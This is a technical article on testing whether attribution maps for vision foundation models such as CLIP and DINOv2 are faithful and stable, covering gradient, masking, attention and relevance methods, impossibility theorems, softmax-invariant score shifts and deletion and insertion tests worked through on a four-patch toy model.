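# Testing whether explanations of vision foundation models are faithful and stable

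## Vision foundation models, their explanations, and what it means to trust one

A vision foundation model is a large image model that a laboratory pretrains on broad data and others reuse for many tasks, such as classifying photographs or estimating depth. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Meta's DINOv2 (2023) are the standard examples. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) still describes DINOv2 as the go-to encoder among models that learn from images alone, and lists CLIP and its relative SigLIP as the most notable among those that learn from images paired with text. The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it produced a particular output for an image.

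Post-hoc explanations are meant to fill that gap. They account for a model's output and are computed after training, without changing the model. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, a survey by Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025), contrasts this approach with models that produce explanations by design. A post-hoc explanation is usually an attribution map, which scores each pixel or patch of the image by its importance to one output. It can also be concept-based, describing the output in terms of recurring visual patterns in the model's internal activations.

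Either kind of explanation is a claim about the model and can be false. A heat map that highlights a dog looks equally convincing whether the model relied on the dog or on a word printed in the corner of the picture. Anyone who wants to act on the map therefore needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning it shows what the model used, and stable, meaning it stays the same when nothing relevant changes.

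### From image to tokens

CLIP (in its most used versions) and DINOv2 are both vision transformers, an architecture introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. For example, a 224 × 224 image with P = 16 gives 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of D numbers (768 in the "Base" size). The model adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, since it would otherwise have no record of where the patch was. It also puts one more vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which starts out the same for every image.

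The sequence $z_0$ of N + 1 vectors then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size. Each layer has two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN rescales each token's vector, and MLP is a small network applied to each token separately. Only MSA, multi-head self-attention, moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares the "query" vector of token i with the "key" vector of every token j and converts the results into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head's output for token i is $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors. The added terms on the right are residual connections, which carry a token's earlier content forward. After the last layer, the class token serves as the summary of the whole image. In an ordinary classifier, a final linear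 layer maps that summary to one number per class, the class logit.

The other N output vectors are the patch tokens. Self-attention does not guarantee that a patch token describes the square of image at its position, though many explanations assume it does. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) tested this on DINOv2 by classifying whole images from one randomly chosen patch token each. Tokens with an unusually large norm gave much higher accuracy than ordinary ones, so they held information about the entire image, which had replaced local detail. The paper proposed adding a few spare tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead.

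Registers are now common. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) describes the output of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2 (Siméoni et al., 2025), as one class token, a handful of register tokens and N patch tokens. But the underlying difficulty remains. In SigLIP 2, according to *RADIO1D* (2026), three patch tokens at the same fixed positions in every image act as summaries of the whole image. An attribution map that shows the importance of those tokens at their positions would highlight three places that may be empty. Information that the class token picks up from a register cannot be placed on the map at all, because a register does not correspond to any part of the image.

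### What CLIP and DINOv2 output

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so that the vectors of a true pair would point in similar directions and those of a false pair would not. Given an image x and a text t, CLIP returns the cosine similarity of their vectors u(x) and v(t):

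$$s(x,t) = \frac{u(x)\cdot v(t)}{\|u(x)\|\,\|v(t)\|}$$

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s(x,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is a learned constant. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a difference of 0.01 between two similarities makes one class 2.7 times as probable as the other. They also point out that the procedure is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder.

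DINOv2 has no text encoder and no classes. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained it on 142 million images with two objectives (*DINOv2*, 2023). The first trains a "student" copy of the network to match the class token of a slowly updated "teacher" copy when the two see different crops of the same image. The second hides some patches from the student and trains it to reproduce the teacher's patch tokens at those positions. The resulting network outputs a list of vectors that are useful for many purposes but not tied to any particular class. To predict ImageNet classes, Oquab and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on its features, which reached 86.5% accuracy with the largest model. Linear probing is widespread. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for example, applies linear probes to 24 frozen models, using the final class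 token as input for CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

### The explained score has to come first

An attribution map always explains a single number, called the explained score. For a model with a fixed list of classes, this is usually the logit of the predicted class. For CLIP, it may be the image's similarity with one prompt, or the softmax probability of that prompt among others. For DINOv2, researchers have to build the score themselves, most often as the logit of a probe. *TRAK* (2023) also starts by choosing an output function, although it traces CLIP's behaviour to training examples rather than image regions.

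Explaining these scores can give different maps of the same image. Suppose a function g(x) is added to every class logit. The softmax probabilities don't change, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that one can give the logit gradients almost any structure without changing any predictions. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) makes the same argument for class activation maps, described below, and proposes explaining the difference between two classes' logits, where g cancels.

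Explaining the probability itself also removes the problem. Its derivative with respect to an input feature $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_j} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_j} - \sum_r p_r \frac{\partial z_r}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class c. *ECSEL* (2026) derives this rule for proportional changes in a feature and reads it as a competition: a feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average over all classes. A patch of fur that lifts "dog" and "cat" equally will show up on a map of the dog similarity and vanish from a map of dog against cat. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-implemented such contrastive maps and extended them to vision transformers, found that working back from the softmax gave explanations more relevant to the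 actual prediction. That does not make the plain logit a wrong choice. "What in this image resembles a dog?" is a sensible question, and it has its own answer.

CLIP's score depends on the wording of the prompt. Radford and colleagues give the example of the class name "boxer", which means a dog in a dataset of pets, but which a text encoder without context could just as well encode as an athlete. An explanation map for "boxer" therefore explains the image's similarity to whatever mix of the two meanings is in the text vector.

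If the model includes a probe, how the probe is trained also matters. Its logits are $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where h(x) is the frozen feature vector. Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged, so a loss computed from those probabilities does not determine which version of the weights training arrives at. A map of a single logit, however, depends on the version. This is the shift problem again, now in a component that the user built. *How to Probe* (2025) found experimentally that attribution quality can depend strongly on how the probe is trained, even though the network underneath stays frozen. The effect held across several pretraining methods, architectures and attribution methods.

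One popular way to explain CLIP is to compare the text vector with each patch token and colour the patches by similarity. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) observes that the raw map tends to favour the background over the named object, contrary to what people expect. This alone does not show a flaw in CLIP, because CLIP's similarity score uses only the class token, not the patch tokens, as *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) notes. The map therefore shows similarities that CLIP never uses for its answer. *No Token Left Behind* (2022) instead computes how much each image patch and each word of the text contributed to the similarity score itself.

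### The main families of explanation

Below, F(x) is the score being explained for image x. The formulas for gradient, attention and random-mask methods follow the notation of *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks thirteen attribution methods on pretrained classifiers.

The simplest map is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes: $M = |\partial F/\partial x|$. It describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image. If the score has levelled off, a feature can be decisive and still have a gradient near zero. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and adding up the gradients on the straight path to x:

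$$M_{IG} = (x-x') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

A further variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation map, works at a chosen layer inside the network. It takes the layer's feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of activations, and weights them by their average gradient:

$$M_{GC} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

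Here Z is the number of grid positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a vision transformer, the patch tokens, arranged in a grid, serve as the feature maps. Nishankar and colleagues had to take these tokens from the input to the last block, because the classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens get no gradient.

Attention rollout follows the attention weights from layer to layer. With $A_L$ as the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over heads, and I as the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, it computes

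$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

and reads the map from the row that belongs to the class token. F appears nowhere in this formula, so rollout draws the same map for "dog" as for "cat". There is also an older doubt about attention as evidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models*, reproduce a case from text classification in which two very different attention patterns over one film review lead to practically the same output.

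Relevance propagation starts from the score F and propagates it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation so that the total is preserved. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, divides the relevance R of the attention output O = AV between the attention weights A and the values V so that $\sum R_A + \sum R_V = \sum R_O$. It replaces the softmax inside attention with a local linear approximation.

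Masking methods treat the model as a closed box. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records the fall in the score, $M_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$. RISE draws N random masks $m_n$ and averages them, weighted by the score that each masked image gets:

$$M_{RISE} = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F(x\odot m_n)\, m_n$$

LIME also scores many masked versions, then fits a linear model $F(x_m) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i m_i$ to them and reports the weights $w_i$, where $m_i$ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if not. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average what a region adds to the score over all sets S of other regions that might already be visible:

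$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big]$$

There are about 10⁵⁹ subsets of 196 patches, so in practice people evaluate only a sample. Anyone using a masking method must also choose what replaces the masked patches. The deletion and insertion scores that researchers use to grade explanation maps also involve masking and replacing parts of the image.

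Concept-based explanations use patterns instead of image locations. They approximate an internal activation as a weighted sum, $h(x) \approx \sum_k c_k(x)\, d_k$, where each direction $d_k$ stands for a pattern, such as fur or wheels, found by comparing activations across many images, and $c_k(x)$ is the amount of that pattern in image $x$. If the score is linear in the activation, $F = w \cdot h(x)$, then concept $k$ contributes $c_k(x)\,(w\cdot d_k)$ to it.

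### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability, localisation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), the usual reference, contrast it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with the correct reasons for an answer. If a classifier detects cows by the pasture, a faithful map marks the pasture, even though that is a poor reason. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Fu and colleagues recall the argument that an explanation mirroring every computation would make the model unnecessary, so any shorter explanation leaves something out.

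An explanation can be plausible without any of this. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems correct where people rely on the explanation, because one that looks wrong at least gives them a reason to check it.

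Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as faint noise in the image or a different random seed in the explanation method. Some researchers treat it as part of faithfulness. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires a faithful attention map to keep its top-ranked patches under small perturbations, on the ground that an explanation is useless for diagnosis if noise can disturb it. This is a fair point about usefulness, but the two properties need separate tests. If noise changes the evidence the model uses, a faithful map should change too, and a map that never changes can be useless.

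Localisation is the share of an attribution map, or of its peaks, that falls on a marked object. A common version is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies inside a box around the object. Localisation measures agreement with an annotator, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. It is also easy to score well on. In the 1,000 photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the box covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61.

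An explanation method that marked the centre of every image without using the model would be perfectly stable. It would also localise well and look plausible, because photographers usually put things in the middle. Nishankar and colleagues remark that centre-weighted maps land inside the box on nearly every image. But the method would be completely unfaithful, since it would give the same map for a model with random weights. Real methods can also score well on one of these properties and poorly on another. On a standard vision transformer, attention rollout was the most stable of the thirteen methods in that benchmark, but its localisation score was 0.64, barely above the random point.

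Suppose a photograph shows a dog with the word "dog" printed underneath, and a model relies on the printed word. This is plausible, since Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learns to read text in images, although being able to read a caption does not prove that the model relies on it. A map that marks the caption is faithful, but most viewers would call it broken, and it scores zero on localisation.

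### A toy model with four patches

A model small enough to work out by hand makes these distinctions exact. The image has four patches: the dog's head H, its body B, some grass G and a caption C. Each is either present (1) or masked (0), and the score for "dog" is

$$f = 3C + H + 2HB$$

The caption alone adds 3 to the score, and the head alone adds 1. Having both the head and the body adds another 2, and the grass adds nothing, so the full image scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6.

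If we remove one patch at a time, the score of 6 falls by 3 without the caption, 3 without the head, 2 without the body and 0 without the grass. These drops add up to 8 rather than 6 because removing either the head or the body also removes the bonus, so the bonus is counted twice.

Shapley values divide the bonus instead. Each patch's value is the average amount it adds when the patches are added in random order. The head always adds 1, and it also adds the bonus of 2 in the half of cases where the body is already there, so its value is 2. The body adds 2 if the head came first and nothing otherwise, so its value is 1. The caption's value is still 3 and the grass's is still 0, which makes the total 6.

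The third map below comes from no computation on f. It is what a person might draw who was asked where the dog is.

| Patch | Drop when removed | Shapley value | Plausible "dog" map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (H) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Body (B) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Grass (G) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Caption (C) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Several of the methods above reproduce one of the first two columns if f is extended to values between 0 and 1. The plain gradient at the full image equals the drops. Integrated Gradients from the fully masked image equals the Shapley values, and so does LIME if it weights all sixteen masked versions equally. RISE, with each patch visible half the time, gives 4 to the caption, 3.5 to the head, 3 to the body and 2.5 to the grass. The 2.5 is the average score over all masks, so only the differences between patches are informative in RISE. The first two columns differ for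 the head and the body, but both are correct. The drops measure how much the full image's score falls when a patch is removed, while the Shapley values measure a patch's average contribution. When patches interact, "what the model used" could mean either.

The choice of score matters here too. Suppose a rival class, "wolf", has the score H + 2HB. The difference between the dog and wolf scores is then 3C, so the choice between them depends only on the caption. Masking the head lowers the dog score by 3 but leaves the probability of dog rather than wolf at about 95%.

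The plausible map assigns no credit to the patch that supplies half the score and some credit to a patch that the model ignores. Its values still add up to 6, as the Shapley values do, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The plausible map also scores best on localisation. With a box around the head and body, 5/6 of the plausible map falls on the dog, compared with 5/8 of the drops and 1/2 of the Shapley values. Its peak is on the head, while the Shapley peak is on the caption.

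## What can be proved about attribution methods

In the toy model, even the values in the hand-drawn "dog" map add up to the full score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values always add up this way, and many users see that as a reason to trust them. Because these methods have exact formulas, one can prove what this property does and does not guarantee.

### Completeness and linearity

Let $\Phi_i(F)$ be the value that a method gives to feature i (a pixel or a patch) when it explains the score F at image x against a baseline x′. A method is complete if its values sum to the change in score from the baseline, and linear if the map of a weighted sum of scores is the same weighted sum of their maps:

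$$\sum_i \Phi_i(F) = F(x)-F(x'), \qquad \Phi_i(aF+bG) = a\,\Phi_i(F)+b\,\Phi_i(G)$$

Shapley values are complete because, in whatever order the patches are added, their contributions add up to the whole change in the score. Integrated Gradients is complete because of the chain rule. Along the straight path from x′ to x, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. The integral of this rate over the path equals both F(x) − F(x′) and the sum of the Integrated Gradients values. This requires F to be smooth enough along the path, which a standard vision transformer easily satisfies because its activation functions are smooth. Software that approximates the integral with a few dozen steps will get a slightly different total.

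The formulas of the other methods settle where they stand:

| Method | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, if F is smooth enough | Yes |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | No (8 instead of 6 in the toy model) | Yes |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad (with signs kept) | No | Yes |
| LIME | Not in general | Only with a plain least-squares fit |
| Grad-CAM | No | No, because it sets negative values to zero |
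| Attention rollout | No | No, because it ignores F |

Relevance propagation also preserves a total, but the total is F(x) itself, not a difference from a baseline. Its rules use the network's internal weights, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps.

A complete attribution map can depend on the choice of baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks, because zero is black for one and white for the other. When both used a black baseline, the maps agreed. Image encoders such as CLIP usually subtract an average colour from every pixel, so an all-zero input is a shade of grey.

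### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the attribution values can infer how the model behaves near the image, such as whether the score would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly. Their theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear, and that the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood around the image. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to include functions that behave one way inside the neighbourhood and quite differently outside it, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

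Under these premises, no rule for reading the values can guarantee better results than guessing. A rule's sensitivity here is its worst-case chance of answering "rises" when the score rises, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of answering "falls" when the score falls. Someone who ignores the map and answers "rises" with probability q has sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule that uses the map can exceed that total.

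An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But the slope at the input is 1 for f and −2 for g, so a small increase in the feature raises f and lowers g.

These two functions are not a freak case. For any numbers a and c, the function

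$$h(x) = (2a-c)\,x + (c-a)\,x^2$$

has attribution a and slope c at the input. Knowing a therefore rules out no value of c. Suppose the rule answers "rises" with probability q when the attribution is a. Some function with that attribution has a positive slope, so sensitivity is at most q. Another has a negative slope, so specificity is at most 1 − q. Linearity extends this to many features. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero (as it does in both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values), then each feature's value is just the change in its own function, and the same construction works for each.

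The theorem puts no condition on architecture, so it covers vision transformers, although Bilodeau and colleagues ran their image experiments only on convolutional networks. It is a worst-case result over the whole model class. A particular trained network may well be better behaved than g, but completeness and linearity do not guarantee this.

The theorem concerns only particular questions, and complete methods do answer others. For example, they correctly give an attribution of 1 for both f and g, because each score falls by exactly 1 if the feature returns to its baseline. The plain gradient got the slopes right, but it would wrongly predict that removing the feature from g raises the score by 2. For questions about small changes, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. At x = 1.1, f is 1.1 and g is 0.77, so one extra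 evaluation tells them apart.

This advice seems right whenever someone has a definite question. With images, the harder part is defining the change, because "slightly more of patch 40" has no obvious meaning. People also often look at an attribution map to find out which question to ask.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that gradients, relevance propagation, Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus background glare and another contains only the glare. The best model subtracts the second pixel from the first. The second pixel carries no information about the signal on its own, but all these methods give it a non-zero value. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to locate the signal in the image, but it isn't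 a failure of faithfulness, because the model does use the pixel.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues, with a machine-checked proof, that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, a complete ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the other, so it cannot be stable. The premise is realistic for images because neighbouring patches of a photograph are highly correlated. The result concerns stability across different models, so it does not apply to someone explaining one fixed copy of CLIP, but it may apply to someone who retrains a probe on DINOv2.

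### What the softmax leaves undetermined

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed on a real network what can go wrong with logit maps because the softmax cancels any term that all logits share. They took VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and added to all its logits the quantity

$$t = 10\sum_k A_{00k}$$

where $A_{00k}$ is the activation of channel k at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The classifier's outputs stayed exactly the same. Yet Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the altered model, since the loss depends only on the probabilities and so has zero derivative with respect to t. Lerma and Lucas point out that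 someone could plant such a change in a shared model and that its users would find it hard to notice.

Even without malicious intent, two training runs might produce models with the same outputs and the same probability gradients but very different logit gradients, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes.

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks they tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret take up this puzzle in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. One can read a classifier's logit for class i as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, so that its gradient becomes

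$$\nabla_x F_i(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i)$$

if all classes are equally common. The map then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of dogs according to the model, and not which changes would separate dogs from cats. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that logit gradients look good when this implied density happens to resemble the real distribution of images. On an 18-layer convolutional network, they added a training term that pushed the two together. The gradient maps improved, while accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image dataset fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Training in the opposite direction made the maps worse. So a map can get better in appearance while the classifier gets worse at its job. For the same reason, they advise anyone who tests maps by masking to track probabilities or accuracy and not logits.

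The softmax argument depends only on the last step of the computation, so it applies to a vision transformer with a classification layer as well as to VGG19. CLIP is a partial exception because OpenAI trained it both to pick the right text for an image and to pick the right image for a text. Adding an amount that depends only on the image to its similarity with every text doesn't change the softmax over texts, but it can change the softmax over images. CLIP's training therefore constrains its raw similarities more than ordinary training constrains logits. When CLIP chooses among prompts for one image, though, an amount added to all the similarities still has no effect on the choice.

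### Maps as local approximations

Gradient maps and complete maps differed for g because they describe it over different ranges. Han and co-authors generalised this observation in 2022. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) restates the idea by defining an explanation as a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the complicated model over a neighbourhood of the input. A plain gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input, Integrated Gradients uses the path between the input and the baseline, and LIME uses masked versions of the image.

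It follows that no method is best in every neighbourhood, unless the model is itself linear. The curve g shows how much the better choice can depend on the neighbourhood. Its tangent at the input is the line 3 − 2x, and its least-squares line between 0 and 1 is x + ½. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues measure faithfulness by the share of points in the neighbourhood where the simple model comes within a chosen tolerance of the real one. With a tolerance of 0.25, the tangent scores 100% between 0.9 and 1.1 but only 29% between 0 and 1. The least-squares line scores 4% on the first range and 82% on the second.

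Anyone who reports that one attribution method is more faithful than another has chosen a neighbourhood of inputs on which to compare them, even if they didn't realise it. The infidelity score, which grades attribution maps using random masks, likewise depends on which masks are used. This holds for any model F that can be evaluated, whatever its architecture. The choice matters in practice for images because masked photographs can be unlike anything in the training data, so we may learn little from a good fit on them about how the model treats normal photographs.

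### Backward rules that lose the later layers

The theorems above leave open whether a map depends on the whole network at all. For some methods it barely does. Relevance propagation has a variant, the z⁺ rule, that passes relevance backwards only through positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w^+_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k\,w^+_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit i, $w^+_{ij}$ is its weight to unit j in the next layer with negative values set to zero, and $R_j$ is the relevance that has reached unit j. If activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and co-authors proved that, under suitable conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose output has the same pattern for every input.

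A network with two units per layer illustrates this. Suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the same unit in the layer before and 40% to the other unit. Starting all the relevance at "dog" gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, and starting it at "cat" gives (0.4, 0.6). After two layers the pairs are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). After five they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002), so the two classes have practically the same map. The total is always exactly 1, so checking the sum would not detect this. In experiments that replace the later layers with random weights, maps from such rules hardly change, which agrees with the proof. The proof does not apply to a plain gradient, because it multiplies matrices with entries of both signs.

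It does not apply directly to a vision transformer either, because activations there can be negative, so it does not settle whether AttnLRP or other relevance rules made for transformers lose information in this way. Attention rollout, however, has the same weakness by construction. Each matrix ½(A + I) has no negative entries and its rows sum to one, so every layer replaces the rows of R with weighted averages of those rows, which cannot be further apart than the originals. Once the rows are nearly equal, later attention layers have almost no influence on the map. How close the rows get in twelve layers depends on the model's attention weights.

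### Consistency and sufficiency

A general definition of faithfulness would let one compare methods without a new theorem for each. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose one for any classifier f with any explanation function e. They split faithfulness into two probabilities over images x′ drawn from a distribution μ, the images that the system will meet in use:

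$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x')=f(x) \mid e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x')=f(x) \mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big)$$

Consistency means that images with the same explanation should get the same label. Sufficiency means that every image an explanation applies to should get the same label, even if the image's own explanation is different. If "contains a zebra" explains why the model labelled one photograph savannah, other photographs with a zebra should get that label too, including those explained by "contains a baobab tree". Averaging over μ, the distribution of images, gives a score for the whole system.

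Shapley values are perfectly consistent, because two images with identical values have the same total and hence the same score. Gradients are not, because a gradient determines a function only up to a constant. LIME is not either, as Dasgupta and colleagues show by applying it to a model that outputs 1 when two features have the same sign. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels, but LIME returns the same explanation for both. Sufficiency is harder to use with attribution maps, because it's unclear when one image's map "applies to" another image, and Dasgupta and colleagues analyse such methods by consistency alone.

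An explainer can be perfectly consistent even if the patches it marks never affected the model's prediction. For example, it could mark the top-left patch for every "dog" and the next patch for every "cat", because the map would then always identify the label. An explainer that returned the entire image would also be perfectly consistent. Low consistency is still evidence against an explanation.

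To estimate either quantity from n sampled images, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each image with the others that share its explanation:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(N_i>1)\,\frac{S_i-1}{N_i-1}$$

$N_i$ counts the sampled images that have the same explanation as image i (for sufficiency, the images to which that explanation applies), and $S_i$ counts how many of these also have image i's label. Both counts include image i itself. An explanation that occurs only once contributes zero, so the estimate is too low when explanations rarely repeat. In a test on movie reviews, an explainer that highlighted every word scored 0.0 on both measures, although its true value was 1. On census data, the estimated consistency of Shapley values was 0.02, and rounding them to one decimal place raised it to 0.95. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that if explanations never repeat,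 no finite sample is enough to distinguish a perfectly faithful explainer from one that scores 0.5.

The bound guarantees a mean-squared error of at most ε once the number of images reaches (12/ε) ln(3/ε) times the number of possible explanations. This requires too many images for attribution maps of photographs, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible maps even if one keeps only the ten highest of 196 patches and ignores their order. Reducing each map to the cell of a 4 × 4 grid that contains its peak leaves 16 explanations, and about 110,000 images then guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1 (ε = 0.01). Fewer may be enough in practice, but this reduction discards most of the map.

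The definitions apply to vision transformers as they do to any other classifier, though the experiments used text and tabular data. For DINOv2, f is the network together with its probe. The scores also depend on the data distribution μ. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different mixes of labels, Shapley values were the most consistent of four methods in one population, while Anchors, which explains predictions with simple rules, was the most consistent in the other. A consistency score measured on holiday photographs therefore may not hold for chest X-rays.

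## Masking tests

Given the impossibility theorem, the only safe way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. Masking tests grade attribution maps this way. They hide the patches that a map ranks as important, run the model on the masked image and compare the new score with what the map implies. These tests need no annotators and work on any model one can run.

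### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two best-known masking tests together with the RISE method itself. The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, and compute the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed.

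A low area is good, because hiding what the model uses should lower the score quickly. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so there a high area is good. With n equal steps and $x_k$ for the image after step k, the trapezoid rule gives the area as a share of the full score:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F(x_{k-1})+F(x_k)}{2F(x)}$$

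The four-patch toy model from the first section is a good test case. It gives 3 points for the caption, 1 for the head, and 2 more for the head and body together. The Shapley map ranks the patches caption, head, body, grass, and the hand-drawn dog map ranks them head, body, grass, caption.

| Score after each step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Shapley map | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
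| Deletion, dog map | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, Shapley map | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Insertion, dog map | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.42 |

The Shapley map scores best of the three maps on both tests, and no other order of the four patches does better on either. The insertion and deletion areas both average 0.43 over all 24 possible orders. The dog map, which had the best localisation, is therefore slightly worse than a random ranking on insertion and clearly worse on deletion.

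Both areas depend only on the order of the patches, so setting the caption's Shapley value to 100 and leaving the others unchanged would give the same result. How the software breaks ties can also change the result. The map of single removals gives the caption and the head 3 each, and its insertion area is 0.67 if the software takes the caption first but 0.58 if it takes the head first.

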